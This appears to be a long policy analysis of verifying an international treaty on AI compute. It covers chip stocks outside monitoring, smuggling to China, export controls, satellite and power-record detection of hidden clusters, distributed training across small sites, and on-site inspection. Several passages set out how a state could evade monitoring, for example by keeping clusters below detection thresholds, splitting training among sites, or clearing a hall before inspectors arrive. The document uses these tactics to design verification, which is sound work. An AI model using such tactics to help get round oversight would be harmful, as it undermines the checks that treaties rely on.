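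If the hardware survived those attacks and the tests proved accurate, the inspecting party could reasonably make routine visits less often, perhaps twice a year instead of monthly. It should be more reluctant to give up short-notice visits, because a government with two weeks' notice and genuine chips in storage could replace 1,000 altered chips by swapping 125 servers before the inspectors arrived.

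## How many AI chips lie outside any monitoring scheme

Even hardware that no state could tamper with would monitor only the chips that carry it, and very few do today. Nvidia's location software covers more than 100,000 chips. If all of them were recent models, each with the computing power of two or three H100s, they would amount to 200,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the software covers roughly 1% of that total and a smaller share of what exists now.

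A treaty would cover more chips, because governments would order owners to declare them. It would still have trouble covering unregistered old chips, smuggled chips, chips from factories that outsiders cannot inspect, and perhaps gaming cards.

### Who owns the chips

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press. Koopmanschap and Barten cite its estimate of 20.2 million chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of small known companies and unknown owners.

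The unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents rather than chips, since Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. Inspectors count devices, so they would have to convert between the two. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s, and Huawei's best chip counts as about half an H100.

The figure for other owners may also be too high. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the institute found in April 2026 that it had overstated this category by about 1 million H100-equivalents because it had not subtracted Oracle's chips. If Koopmanschap and Barten used the uncorrected data, the true figure is closer to 2.4 million.

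A registry could cover most of the world's chips by starting with a handful of companies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the database behind these figures, records who owns the chips but not who uses them or where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had located data centers containing just 15% of the world's chips, although it looked only for large data centers.

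These figures are for the end of 2025, and the stock has grown quickly since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. The other owners would hold between 6 and 9 million of these if their share had stayed the same, but that share may have fallen if the largest companies kept gaining. These numbers are rough. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a 90% range whose top is about twice its bottom.

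### Chips that predate the mechanism

Suppose every chip made from the start of 2027 carried a secure mechanism and no earlier chip did. If the stock grows by a factor *g* each year, the share of old chips after *t* years is:

1 ÷ *g*^*t*

The middle column below uses the recent growth rate, and the right-hand column a much slower one.

| Years after the start | Old chips' share if the stock grows 2.6× a year | If it grows 1.5× a year |
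|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 67% |
| 2 | 15% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 30% |
| 5 | 1% | 13% |

At the recent rate, new chips would make up half the stock within about nine months, somewhat sooner than Scher and Thiergart expected. This seems to favor the hardware approach, which could cover 94% of the world's computing power in three years without anyone modifying old chips.

However, the share falls only because the total rises. There would still be 50 million H100-equivalents without the mechanism, and 5,000 of them are enough to exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under five days. Old chips might also become more dangerous as algorithms improve. If the threefold yearly gain assumed in the draft treaty continued, in three years one old chip could do what takes 27 today.

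The treaty might also slow the growth, since the draft allows caps on chip production. If production stopped, the share of chips without the mechanism would stay at 100%. A government that wants to rely mainly on hardware for verification therefore has a reason to require the mechanism well before any treaty limits production. At the current growth rate, each year of delay would also multiply the number of chips without the mechanism by 2.6.

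Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical lifespan of AI chips at three to six years, but a chip that a cloud company retires may still work. About 98% of chips would survive five years at the fault rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite. Retirement could make monitoring harder if chips passed from five giant companies to thousands of small buyers. Someone would have to confirm that the owners had destroyed their retired chips.

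This problem is probably manageable for large owners, because they have purchase records and known buildings. Inspectors could attach outside monitoring devices to their old machines or have the owners switch those machines off. Old chips whose owners do not come forward are much harder to deal with.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling to China gives some idea of how many chips can disappear from the records. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about 3% of the world's computing power at the time and a third of China's.

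Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China and smuggling that nobody noticed. It assumed that investigators and journalists detect about 25% of smuggling, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. This gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the amount each one sells, which gave 700,000.

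Two cases account for about 90% of the total in the list of allegations. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, which Epoch AI counts as 141,000 H100-equivalents. In the other, chips equivalent to 111,000 H100s appear to be missing from the data centers of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Courts had not yet tested most of the allegations when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026.

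Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000. The analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

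Customs records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This covers only one route, and some of those servers may also appear in the list of allegations. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found more diverted chips in six months of government records and thinks its count is almost certainly too low.

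Smuggling these chips into China breaks American law, but selling them inside China is not illegal. If China joined a treaty and meant to comply, it could presumably find many of them in its own companies' data centers and declare them. But other governments could not check the declaration against their own records. A declaration of 290,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would match the bottom of Epoch AI's range, but China could have another 1.3 million and still be within that range. Hardware checks would not reduce this uncertainty unless the chips already carried the verification mechanism when they were smuggled.

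### Chips made in China

American tracking requirements do not apply to chips that Chinese companies design and make. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the most important of these companies, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with AI processors, as the main bottleneck.

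The Council on Foreign Relations considers a deliberately generous case in which Huawei makes 2 million AI chips in 2026. If each were as good as Huawei's best, together they would equal about 1 million H100s. That is little compared with the world's stock, but a secret cluster equal to 5,000 H100s would need only 10,000 of the Huawei chips, or 0.5% of the year's output. Foreign governments would have to know Huawei's output very precisely to notice that many missing. The Council's generous case for 2025 was double the highest public estimate, so outsiders are far from knowing the output that precisely.

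Estimates of China's total computing power are no more exact. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The figure includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, so an estimate of only the chips in the country would be lower. The range spans 3 million H100-equivalents, so a treaty that limits clusters to 16 H100-equivalents could not rely on subtracting declared chips from such a total to find undeclared ones.

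Monitoring at the factory could solve the problem for new chips. China would have to let foreign representatives into factories it regards as strategic, and the United States would presumably have to offer something similar in return. China would also have to build a mechanism that Americans trust into its chips. This is the hard case from the previous section, because the suspected state would control both the design and the manufacturing.

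### Gaming cards

Epoch AI leaves gaming cards out of its totals, as do Koopmanschap and Barten, and there seems to be no good public estimate of the cards' combined capacity. If each card did a tenth of an H100's work, it would take 50,000 of them to match a cluster of 5,000 H100s. Buying that many might attract attention, and training one model across them would be difficult because they are not built to exchange data quickly.

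This protection is much weaker for the draft treaty's smallest clusters. On the same assumption, 160 cards would match 16 H100s, and a small company could own that many for rendering films. Nobody seems likely to fit a treaty mechanism to every gaming computer, so hardware checks would probably miss clusters of gaming cards.

### How much might remain

A serious agreement would shrink some of these groups considerably. Suppose a census found 95% of the 2.4 million H100-equivalents that other owners held at the end of 2025, and China declared half of the 660,000 that smugglers had probably delivered by then. That would leave 120,000 in the first group and 330,000 in the second, or 450,000 in all.

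The monitoring scheme would then cover about 98% of the world's AI computing power. The remaining 2% would be enough for 90 clusters of 5,000 H100s each, which would concern even Baker and colleagues, who worry only about thousands of chips running for months. These chips would probably have many owners in many places, and a state would have to bring enough of them together without being noticed. The assumptions are invented, but the result is not very sensitive to them, since a remainder one-tenth the size would still supply nine such clusters.

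### Export controls as a trial

American export controls are the closest thing to a practical trial of hardware checks. They are an easier test than a treaty would be, because the opponents are mostly smugglers and the companies that use them.

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", Transformer reported. The company's position has since changed in stages. Nvidia first described its monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, as "opt-in". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* then reported that cloud providers in the region would have to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the requirement Nvidia announced in November 2026 applies to foreign "neoclouds", newer cloud companies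 that mainly rent out AI chips.

World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* describes the tool as a way for a customer to prove the identity and location of its chips during an audit, not as a GPS tracker in the chip or a remote off switch. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, carries out these audits.

This works for a customer who wants to show that its chips are in the right place. It does little by itself against the usual method of smuggling, in which a shell company in Malaysia or another third country buys the chips, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Such a company doesn't have to install the software. Nvidia could still notice that some chips it sold were not reporting, but it would then have to find out why.

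The Chip Security Act would require location or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion. An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking was untested and might be technically infeasible.

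*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defense bill contained the act by early November. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed in early December to include it in the final version. Congress still had to pass that bill, though it has passed an annual defense bill every year for half a century.

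Even if it becomes law, the act will leave out most of the world's AI chips. It applies to exports, and Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. An American export law doesn't need to track those chips, but a treaty with China would have to cover them.

A chip's location also isn't enough to show whether it was supplied legally. In May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a license to supply advanced chips to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. A chip can therefore be in Malaysia, as its owner reports, and still have been supplied illegally if the owner's ultimate parent is in China and the exporter had no license.

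Chinese companies can also rent chips remotely in Southeast Asian data centers, without moving anything across a border. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule to restrict this. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the rule as a limit on shipments to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, while Eastland calls it a first step toward keeping Chinese firms out of clusters that could train advanced models. All of these chips would pass a location check. To detect a violation, someone has to establish who is using them, and Nvidia has started asking cloud companies for assurances about that.

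Nvidia's planned visits to customers' sites will help only if the visitors look for signs of smuggling. One order in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases, worth $120 million, was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, but they were there to make sure the equipment was properly installed.

### What a silent chip means

When a registered chip stops reporting, the inspecting party does not learn why. The chip may be broken, in storage, on a truck or behind a failed network switch. Its owner may have sold it or deleted the reporting software. It may also be in use training a forbidden model in a hidden building.

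Many chips send no signal simply because they have not been installed yet. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but that only 16 million were operating, assuming a delay of about three months between sale and use. On that assumption, a fifth of the total was sending no signal, and nearly all of it was presumably in warehouses, in transit or waiting for a data center to open.

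A state could hide a violation among the chips it claims are in storage. Suppose it has 200,000 registered H100s in storage and secretly runs another 5,000 that it claims are there too. Only 2.4% of the 205,000 chips would then be missing from the warehouses. If inspectors arrived without warning and asked to see 120 of the chips, chosen at random, they would have about a 95% chance of finding that at least one was missing.

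Having the owner deliver the selected chips to an embassy, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, would work less well here. Only about three of the 120 would come from the hidden cluster, and if the cluster were a few hours from the embassy, the state could unplug those three, deliver them on time and keep the other 4,997 running. An inspector who sees a chip in its box in the warehouse has better evidence, and can seal the room to explain why the chip sends no signals later.

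The inspecting party also has to ask questions soon after chips stop reporting, since a hidden cluster of that size could break the limit within days. If the inspecting party treated every gap of a few hours as suspicious, power cuts and repairs would cause many false alarms. Longer gaps and larger groups of chips are better reasons for a visit, but a patient state could remove a few chips at a time and claim they had failed.

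Site visits can show that chips are unaccounted for without showing where they are. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia cataloged the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The visits did not locate the other 50,000, and Epoch AI's estimate allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. To find them, inspectors would need to know what other sites to visit.

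## Whether undeclared clusters can be found so that inspectors know where to go

A government that suspects a rival of hiding chips needs a location before it can request an inspection. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes large clusters as physical and hard to miss, which is true of the biggest ones. Koopmanschap and Barten tried to work out how small a cluster must be to go unnoticed.

They divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as clusters get smaller. Governments can cut power to a known site if monitoring breaks down there, and can halt production at a handful of factories if new chips are escaping monitoring, but they have no similar last resort for a site they don't know about.

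### How detectability falls with size

In satellite images, a data center differs from other buildings mainly in its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kilowatt per H100, so a cluster of 10,000 gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, or 13 by the estimate of 130 megawatts for 100,000 chips. Operators usually remove that much heat with rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The building needs only about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual.

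A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter container, and its outdoor cooling units resemble equipment on 43% of American commercial buildings. Aircraft can take much sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures still show only the outside of a building, and the aircraft need access to the other country's airspace.

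Electricity records can also help find undeclared clusters, because most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while AI chips tend to run around the clock. But so do smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts, so a steady 10-megawatt load doesn't by itself indicate AI. A 100-kilowatt cluster would be hard to pick out among millions of ordinary customers. The inspecting party also has to get the records from utilities in the country it suspects.

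Koopmanschap and Barten rate the physical methods as follows, by the size of the site in H100-equivalents:

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, no concealment | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Satellites, active concealment | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft, no concealment | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Aircraft, active concealment | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
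| Power records, no concealment | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
| Power records, active concealment | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Human sources and documents lose less of their effectiveness as sites get smaller. If nobody is hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten think that informants, permits, sales records and company papers could be at least partly effective at all four sizes, although a smaller site employs fewer people and produces less paperwork. If someone is hiding it, finding it depends on what intelligence agencies can achieve by combining their methods, which is hard to judge from public information.

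How well a cluster is hidden matters more than which physical method is used to look for it. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they do not rule it out. They also say researchers have barely investigated concealment, so the ratings for hidden sites are closer to informed guesses than measurements.

Sensors that pick up ground vibrations, noise or electromagnetic emissions might help detect underground sites. They have to be near the site, so they are useful for checking a suspected site but not for searching a whole country.

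### What the 10-megawatt figure rests on

The claim that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts is based partly on the reasoning about cooling equipment and partly on one test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer built an image classifier to recognize data centers in pictures. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

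Four sites are too few to show that small data centers can't be found. A classifier that recognized half of all small data centers would miss all four about 6% of the time. None of the missed sites was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test provides little evidence of where in that range detection begins to fail. The cooling argument partly fills this gap, because the most distinctive equipment becomes uneconomic somewhere between 5 and 10 megawatts.

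Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their threshold rests on this single piece of open research, which they think is enough to show that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents but not that it is impossible below that. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished abilities.

The test was also easier than a real search, because a program that recognizes a data center in a picture must either be given the right picture or scan a whole country. Epoch AI starts its own mapping with news, satellite images and earlier research, then confirms the details with permits and company disclosures. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI expects to miss some data centers because no news report, rumor or database mentions them, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could hold a significant amount of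 AI computing power. The 100-megawatt threshold is ten times the size at which Clymer's classifier began to miss sites. Epoch AI was also searching a fairly open country, where most owners weren't hiding their data centers.

A cluster that stays below a fixed power threshold can also hold more computing power every year, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google data center in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 megawatts, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in 2028. At those ratios, 10 megawatts supports about 8,400 H100-equivalents today and would support about 23,000 in 2028. If satellites still detect only sites above 10 megawatts by then, the largest cluster they can miss will have almost three times as much computing power as it does today. This growth matters most if new chips can escape monitoring, because a hidden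 cluster made of old chips would not benefit from it.

### Too many possible addresses

Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023, with 70% confidence, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts. They estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 100 H100s. The first estimate was probably low even then, because they lacked data on many Chinese sites and on data centers that companies run for themselves.

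There seems to be no newer public count of the world's data centers by size. SynMax's *How accurate is our data center forecasting?* lists 886 campuses with a total capacity of 372 gigawatts, but this is a vendor's figure and covers only the projects it tracks. The campuses average 420 megawatts, so the list mostly covers very large sites, many of which are presumably unfinished. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also concentrates on the largest facilities.

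Inspectors can't simply visit every candidate site, even going by the old numbers. A country with a quarter of the world's data centers would have 84 to 331 above 10 megawatts and 2,500 to 7,500 above 0.1 megawatts. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows 20 challenge inspections a year. At that rate, inspectors would need 4 to 17 years to visit every site above 10 megawatts and 125 to 375 years to visit every site above 0.1 megawatts.

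Inspectors would not visit every data center, since owners would declare many and public records would explain others. But a hidden cluster could be in a building that its owner doesn't call a data center, so the search would have to include ordinary buildings. If a classifier examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would produce 1,000 false leads, enough to fill 50 years of challenge inspections at 20 a year.

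A second method can shorten the list. If power records cleared 95% of the flagged buildings, 50 false leads would remain. But each method can miss the real site. If each has an 80% chance of detecting it, the chance that it is still on the list after both is only 64%.

Koopmanschap and Barten find the combination of satellite and power data so effective because they treat the two as independent, which may be too optimistic for false leads. A refrigerated warehouse has conspicuous cooling equipment and uses power all night, so it would look suspicious in both. If half of the buildings flagged by satellites also had steady power use, 500 false leads would remain instead of 50. Inspectors would then depend on someone with inside knowledge, or on the other government's explanations, to decide which ones to visit.

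### Whether a visit could come in time

A cluster's address is more useful to inspectors if they get it before the forbidden training run ends. The table shows how long H100s would take to reach various totals of computation at 40% of their peak speed in the draft treaty's baseline number format.

| H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
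| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years |

With less precise 8-bit numbers, all of these times fall by half.

Under the draft treaty, an accused state could delay a visit by six days. In that time, a secret cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach twice the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, even if the other side became suspicious the moment the chips were switched on. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have about three weeks to spare, and if it were 10^27, almost eight years. A late visit could not prevent the first violation, but it could still expose it and stop another.

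More time also gives other governments more chances to find the site. If they had a 5% chance of finding it each month, their chance would rise to 40% over a ten-month run and to more than 99% over an eight-year run. The 5% is invented, and a site that survives its first year may be better hidden than average, so the last figure is probably too high. Still, a search that is almost useless for enforcing a limit of 10^24 could be quite effective for enforcing a limit of 10^27.

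The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare cover this whole range. One by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP, while *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would both set the limit at 10^27. *A Narrow Path* would also ban clusters faster than about 10,000 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* would ban those faster than about 100,000. Satellites can probably find clusters that large if nobody is hiding them. But both proposals would also regulate clusters a hundred times smaller, down to about 100 and 1,000 H100s, and physical searches work much less well at those sizes.

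A patient state could use a smaller cluster for longer, though not indefinitely. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula for the longest training run worth starting:

maximum length = 1 ÷ (growth of hardware + growth of software + growth of spending)

A training run has a maximum useful length. If a developer trains for longer, a rival who starts later with better chips, better algorithms or more money will finish with a better model. At today's growth rates in hardware, software and spending, the maximum is about four and a half months. A treaty that slowed progress would raise it, because a secret project would gain less by waiting. Rahman assumes that under the draft treaty hardware would improve by 6% a year and software by 50%, while spending would grow by 3%, which gives a maximum of about two years.

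In two years, 10,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a single site at the edge of what satellites can find would reach only a quarter of a 10^27 FLOP limit. But if the compute needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, in about 15 months a run of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP would achieve what takes 10^27 today. With the slower software progress that Rahman assumes, this would take almost three and a half years.

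*Is a pause enforceable?*, a forum post that summarizes the detection study, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. One reader replied by quoting the study's statement that concealed sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 can't be ruled out. The conclusion also doesn't account for training time. A run that needs 10,000 chips to finish in one month needs only 1,000 to finish in ten months, so a state willing to wait could stay below the threshold.

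### Training spread over many sites

Searching for a single suspicious building becomes less useful if a state can split its training run among many ordinary ones. Until recently this was impractical, because chips that train a model together normally exchange results after every step, which requires connections thousands of times faster than home internet.

Newer methods reduce the traffic between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its share of the data for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Each site then continues from the combined version. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet by sites that exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

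Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate what a well-funded developer could do with such methods under the draft treaty's rules. He assumed a limit of 16 H100-equivalents per site, ordinary internet connections and two years of training. He estimates that the hardware to reach 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.6 million and require only two sites. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost $31 million and require a few dozen sites, and reaching 10^26 would cost $3.8 billion and require several thousand.

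The larger runs would be very inefficient, because copies of the model drift apart while they train separately and each small site has too little memory for a large model. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion network would produce a model about as good as one from an ordinary run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the nominal total. He thinks this calculation is somewhat too harsh, because developers often prefer a smaller model that is cheaper to use. Even so, a government that spent billions of dollars to break a 10^26 limit would not get a model as capable as those the limit was meant to prevent.

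His results also become less certain as the networks grow. The largest published run that used these methods reached 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and he took the main efficiency estimates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, so extending them to thousands of sites is a big step. The result that most damages the draft treaty requires the least extrapolation, because the treaty's limit is only twice the size of a run that developers have already completed, and two sites are well within the range of the experiments.

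Distributed training weakens inspection by splitting a project across sites too small for satellites or power records to pick out. Even if inspectors find one, closing it removes only a fraction of the project's computing power, about 3% if a few dozen sites contribute equally. A small cluster may also be legal on its own, so inspectors would have to show that it was working with others, and Rahman doubts that they always could.

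More sites also mean more chances of exposure. Suppose inspectors have a 1% chance each year of learning about each site. Over two years, the chance that they find at least one is 4% for two sites, about 50% for 34 and practically 100% for several thousand. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that inspecting one site might produce evidence that leads to the rest, and that technicians who maintain the sites might report them. This is a good argument for a network of tens of thousands of sites, the size the post discusses, but it does not help much with two.

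MIRI has also changed the draft treaty's definition of a cluster that owners must register. It now covers any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, as well as any with more computing power. According to the post, this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. The change is worthwhile for such models, but it would hardly affect a training run just above the treaty's own limit, because that run needs so little hardware.

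Governments could respond by requiring owners to register even smaller clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that this would make tracking more difficult and more intrusive. It would also add thousands of owners to the register, most of them harmless. Internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, but Rahman expects a determined developer to evade them. Seferis and Fist are more optimistic about catching developers who split a run among rented chips, because cloud companies can compare information about their customers' workloads. Their method might catch a company that rents from several providers if those providers share what they know, but it would not find chips that a state owns and has never declared.

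A similar problem arises with larger sites under treaties with higher limits. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each would all be below the size that satellites can reliably find, but together they would have 10,000 H100s. If splitting the chips across sites reduced their efficiency by 40%, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in about seven weeks instead of a month. Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments may have to monitor even relatively small data centers.

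### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Distributed training is one reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for buildings. A distributed run usually needs more chips than a run in a single cluster, so Rahman expects a chip registry to be particularly effective against it.

Factory tracking also shortens the search. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if no new chips escape tracking, governments need to look for hidden sites only when the agreement begins. Three companies make the fast memory for AI chips, and one makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, so governments have few places to watch. They could still lose chips in transit. Secret factories could also become feasible if much simpler chips were enough for a violation, though such a factory would be bigger and easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

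This reply is convincing for chips that nobody has made yet, but much less so for existing ones, of which perhaps a million have no known owner. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much computing power China could divert without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, if China started a year before an agreement and the United States competently enforced the group's proposed policies. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the estimate as 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's total. If the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, that would be 50,000 to 700,000. The group says that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain. But even 50,000 would be more than enough to exceed any of the proposed limits up to 10^26 within two months, if China could use the chips in one place.

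So governments would probably need to track chips and also search for the ones they had lost. Tracking can help the search, because a chip record may contain clues that a satellite image lacks. If 5,000 registered H100s stop reporting, the inspecting party knows who owned them, where they last were and the date of their last report. It also knows that they would draw about 6.5 megawatts if run together. Analysts could then look for a building whose power use rose by about that much after that date, rather than for any building with unusual cooling. Suppose the country had 1,000 suspicious buildings. If a tenth were close enough to the chips' last known location, and one in 20 of those had a new load of the right size, inspectors would have only five to visit.

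The lead would be weaker if the state had split the chips among many sites, since no single building would show the expected increase. It would also weaken with time, because the chips could be moved farther away and more buildings would have new equipment. Rahman expects a large number of chips going silent to alert the authorities to an evasion attempt. A few dozen probably would not, though 32 H100s are enough for the two-site run in his simulations.

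Sales records are less useful for finding chips that never reported to anyone. They can identify the last known buyer, and investigators can then examine its offices and bank accounts and question its employees. But as with Megaspeed's missing chips, the records do not show where the chips are now. Inspectors would most likely have to get the address of a small, well-hidden cluster of old chips from someone who had worked there or from an intelligence agency.

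## What inspectors can establish inside a data center

Inspectors who have found the right building and got inside still have to show what happened there. Hastings-Woodhouse is right that they would find no physical traces on the chips that distinguish permitted computations from forbidden ones. An H100 used last month to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions, and cutting the power erases its working memory. But a data center also contains cables, meters, disks and people, and evidence is much harder to remove from some of these than from software.

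### What survives a day's notice

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the inspected state up to 24 hours to open a suspected site. The table gives rough estimates of how quickly the state could get rid of each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Time needed to remove or alter it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Power connection and cooling plant | Weeks or months | The most computing the building could support |
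| Chips, racks and cables | Hours or days | How many chips are there and how many can work together |
| Electricity records | Minutes for the owner's copy, longer for the utility's | When the site was busy |
| Staff knowledge | A day is enough to coach people or send them away | Who worked on what |
| Stored models, data and logs | Minutes | What the chips did, if the files are genuine |
| Running software | Seconds | What the chips are doing now |

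A determined state would find it easier to delete the files than to remove the chips, though it could empty a fairly large hall in a day. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 ordinary servers. If two people need half an hour to unplug a server and load it onto a truck, 26 two-person crews working around the clock could clear the hall in 24 hours. But the draft lets other parties watch the site and search the trucks, and the empty racks and 13 megawatts of cooling would remain.

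### When the chips are the violation

Inspectors can check compliance with some rules without evidence of what the chips computed. Under the draft treaty, a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility is a breach, whatever it was used for. So are chips that the owner declared to be switched off but that are drawing power, and fast cables between groups of chips that the rules require to be separate. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cap on how much computing power a country may own. To verify it, governments need declarations of ownership and a way to rule out hidden clusters, but they don't need to know how anyone uses the chips.

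For these rules, a visit can establish within hours whether there was a violation. Inspectors may still want to know how serious it was, and they can use the chips and electricity bills to calculate an upper limit on the computation performed. If they find 2,000 H100s in a hall that got its power connection 60 days ago, those chips could have performed at most about 4 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% of their peak speed. That is four times the draft treaty's limit on a training run.

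The same hall might be legal under a treaty that banned only training runs above 10^26 FLOP and did not require owners to declare clusters. Inspectors would need to know whether its chips had contributed to a larger run elsewhere. How much a visit can prove therefore depends partly on how the treaty is written. Governments that expect to rely on inspections have a reason to regulate possession of chips as well as their use.

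### Securing and measuring the site

The presence of chips at a declared data center proves nothing, so inspectors have to examine other evidence. They would probably start by securing the perimeter so that nobody can remove anything while they work. Guards can stop people from taking servers out, but someone could still send models out over the network. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits per second can transmit in under three minutes. Cutting the connection would interrupt legitimate services, so inspectors might limit outgoing traffic instead. These measures can preserve only what is still there when inspectors arrive.

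Inspectors also have to confirm they have seen the whole building. Baker and colleagues point to an IAEA practice called design information verification, in which inspectors check a facility's plans against the actual building, sometimes during construction, to rule out hidden rooms and pipes. At a data center, they would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. These checks are much easier at a site they have visited before.

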